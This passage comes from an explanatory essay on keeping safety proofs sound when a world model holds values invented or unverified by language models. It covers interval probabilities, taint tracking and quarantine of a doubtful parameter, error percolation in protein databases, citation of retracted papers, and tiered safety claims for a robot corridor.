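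The makers must also decide whether an unknown probability stays the same over time. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) describes a reading in which the environment picks one of the chains the ranges allow at the start and keeps it. In another reading, an adversary may choose new values at every step. Suppose the probability p that a sensor misses a person could be anything from 0 to 1. If p stays fixed, the chance of a miss on Monday and a detection on Tuesday is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p can change overnight, that chance can be as high as 1. The second reading is more cautious and can reject a safe system. In the interlock case, both readings give 26 per cent because the highest failure rate is the worst choice every day.

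A range that starts at zero raises a further difficulty, since the transition might be impossible. A project may want such a range when a language model has proposed a transition that nobody can confirm. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers models in which a controller also makes choices. It finds that when a range includes zero, checking complex requirements over time becomes like solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton. The paper also derives probabilistic guarantees for ranges learned from sampled data.

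*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends worst-case verification to several agents acting at once and shows that it is feasible on a selection of large benchmarks. A project could put ranges on the probabilities in stochastic games written by language models, such as those in Djaffal and colleagues' benchmark. Ranges would not fix the invented bids and states that were the main fault in those games. The ends of each range also need provenance records, because a language model can invent a range as easily as a number.

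### Marking everything that came from b

Deleting b from one model leaves copies of b and results calculated from it in place elsewhere. For example, the language model may have used the 1.0 m to calculate the scanner range that the robot needs, an engineer may have copied that range into a purchase order, and a colleague may have copied b into the model of a second corridor.

Taint tracking, a technique from computer security, marks data from an untrusted source and everything that a program computes from it. In a world model, the mark would spread along the derivation links in the provenance records, from b to the scanner range, the purchase order and the second corridor. A calculated value is marked if any of its inputs is marked. A safety claim can have several derivations, so it needs a mark only if every derivation contains a marked component. With b marked, the corridor claim stays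 unmarked because it can also be derived from {e, f}.

A project also needs a rule for lifting the mark. A component should lose it only in one of these ways:

- Somebody validates the component directly, with evidence that does not itself come from a marked component.
- Somebody validates or replaces every marked input, and a person or program then recalculates the component from the current inputs.

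If the tape measure and scanner trials support 0.8 m, the tool replaces b and recalculates the scanner range before clearing it. If engineers test the scanner and find that it reliably detects people 3 m away, they can clear a claim about the scanner's actual range while b remains in quarantine. An engineer's signature or another language model's agreement should not release b from quarantine, because neither is a test of b. A successful proof that used b should not release it either, because b was one of its premises.

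The reliability of the marks depends on which links they follow. Following PROV's *used* relation would mark everything a language model wrote after reading a marked document, and soon most of the world model would be marked. Following only *wasDerivedFrom* marks fewer items but misses influences that nobody recorded. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) describe the same need in biology in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. Curators must know both that software inferred an entry and which data contributed to it, so that they can invalidate the entry if those data prove wrong. They add that measuring how much one data point influenced an inference is an open research problem, and that they knew of no practical attempt to record which studies had used which parts of a public dataset.

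### How errors outlive their correction

Protein databases show how errors can spread without such marks. Experiments are slow, so curators and software often copy a description from a similar protein, and that copy may become the source for another. In 2002, Gilks and colleagues published a probabilistic model of how errors spread through such chains and tried it on a simple database. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) applies the theory to databases with several levels and derives the quality to expect at each.

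In a simplified calculation, if the original description has a 0.95 probability of being right and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of not fitting the new protein, the probability that the description is still right after five copies is 0.95 × 0.9⁵ = 0.56. Without a record of the chain of copies, the fifth copy looks as reliable as the first.

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to Gene Ontology data at known rates and measured how they affected the precision of matches between sequences. From this they estimated that the existing error rate was 49 per cent for annotations based on sequence similarity, compared with 13 to 18 per cent for the others. The gap fits the percolation model, but it does not show how much of the error came from repeated copying and how much from a poor first match.

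Copying rarely leaves a visible trace. In one exception, *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries with the misspelling "Putaitve" and attributes them to automated copying. A wrong distance of 1.0 m, however, looks like any other figure.

Pop and colleagues cite an enzyme error from the 1990s whose effects lasted more than 20 years, but they think the overall damage to computational biology has been limited because errors cancel out, disappear in large volumes of data or are found in later experiments. A safety proof has less protection, since one false assumption can invalidate the whole derivation and may not be discovered until an accident happens.

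Publicly withdrawing a source does not solve the problem either. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of 7,813 retracted papers in the biomedical index PubMed. They found that the papers were cited in much the same way after retraction as before. Of 13,252 passages that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. The remaining passages did not all rely on bad results, since a citation can be harmless and an author may have mentioned the retraction elsewhere in the article.

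Indirect use is harder to detect. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier case study that traced one retracted paper to 35 articles describing its methods or results, and then to 161 articles citing those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Anyone checking the reference lists of those 23 for retractions would have missed the connection, just as someone checking the purchase order would find no mention of b.

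Publicity seems to make people more likely to acknowledge a retraction when they cite a paper. Another study in the review looked at Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper linking a vaccine to autism, and found that 72 per cent of citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Few parameters in a world model will ever be notorious, so the warning has to be attached to each copy.

### When little survives

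Critics may object that a largely AI-written model will prove nothing after quarantine, and the arithmetic supports this objection. If a project sets aside 5 per cent of its components, scattered at random, a derivation that uses 50 components has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, chance of remaining intact. If the project sets aside half, almost no derivation of that length will remain intact.

The corridor model is vulnerable too. The claim could still be proved without b only because the makers kept e, which is an engineer's statement without evidence. A rule that barred every untested assumption would leave only a and f, which are not enough to prove that the robot is safe.

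A reply is to publish claims in tiers instead of giving a single verdict. Each tier admits weaker evidence than the one before, using the trust levels from the earlier example:

| Evidence admitted | Assumptions | What becomes provable |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | a, f | If the power goes off when somebody enters, the robot stops before they can reach it |
| Documented or better | a, d, f | The robot stops within 0.2v + v²/4 metres at any speed v |
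| Stated or better | a, c, d, e, f | The robot stops within 0.60 m, and never hits anyone because of the interlock |
| Everything | a, b, c, d, e, f | The brakes also prevent a hit, without the interlock |

With these tiers, the makers can see that they can first prove their main claim at the tier that relies on an engineer's word, and that b adds only the backup. They can also reuse the stopping-distance formula in another corridor, whatever happens to b. Quarantine has not weakened the evidence for the claim, because a proof that mixed all six assumptions had no better support and hid which ones were weak.

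The reply is less convincing for a large model whose main claim appears only in the bottom tier and depends on 300 unvalidated statements. A list of those statements can help engineers plan their tests, but it gives a manager little reason to let the robot run among people. Until the tests are done, the makers could operate the robot with the corridor locked and empty, a condition they can check themselves.
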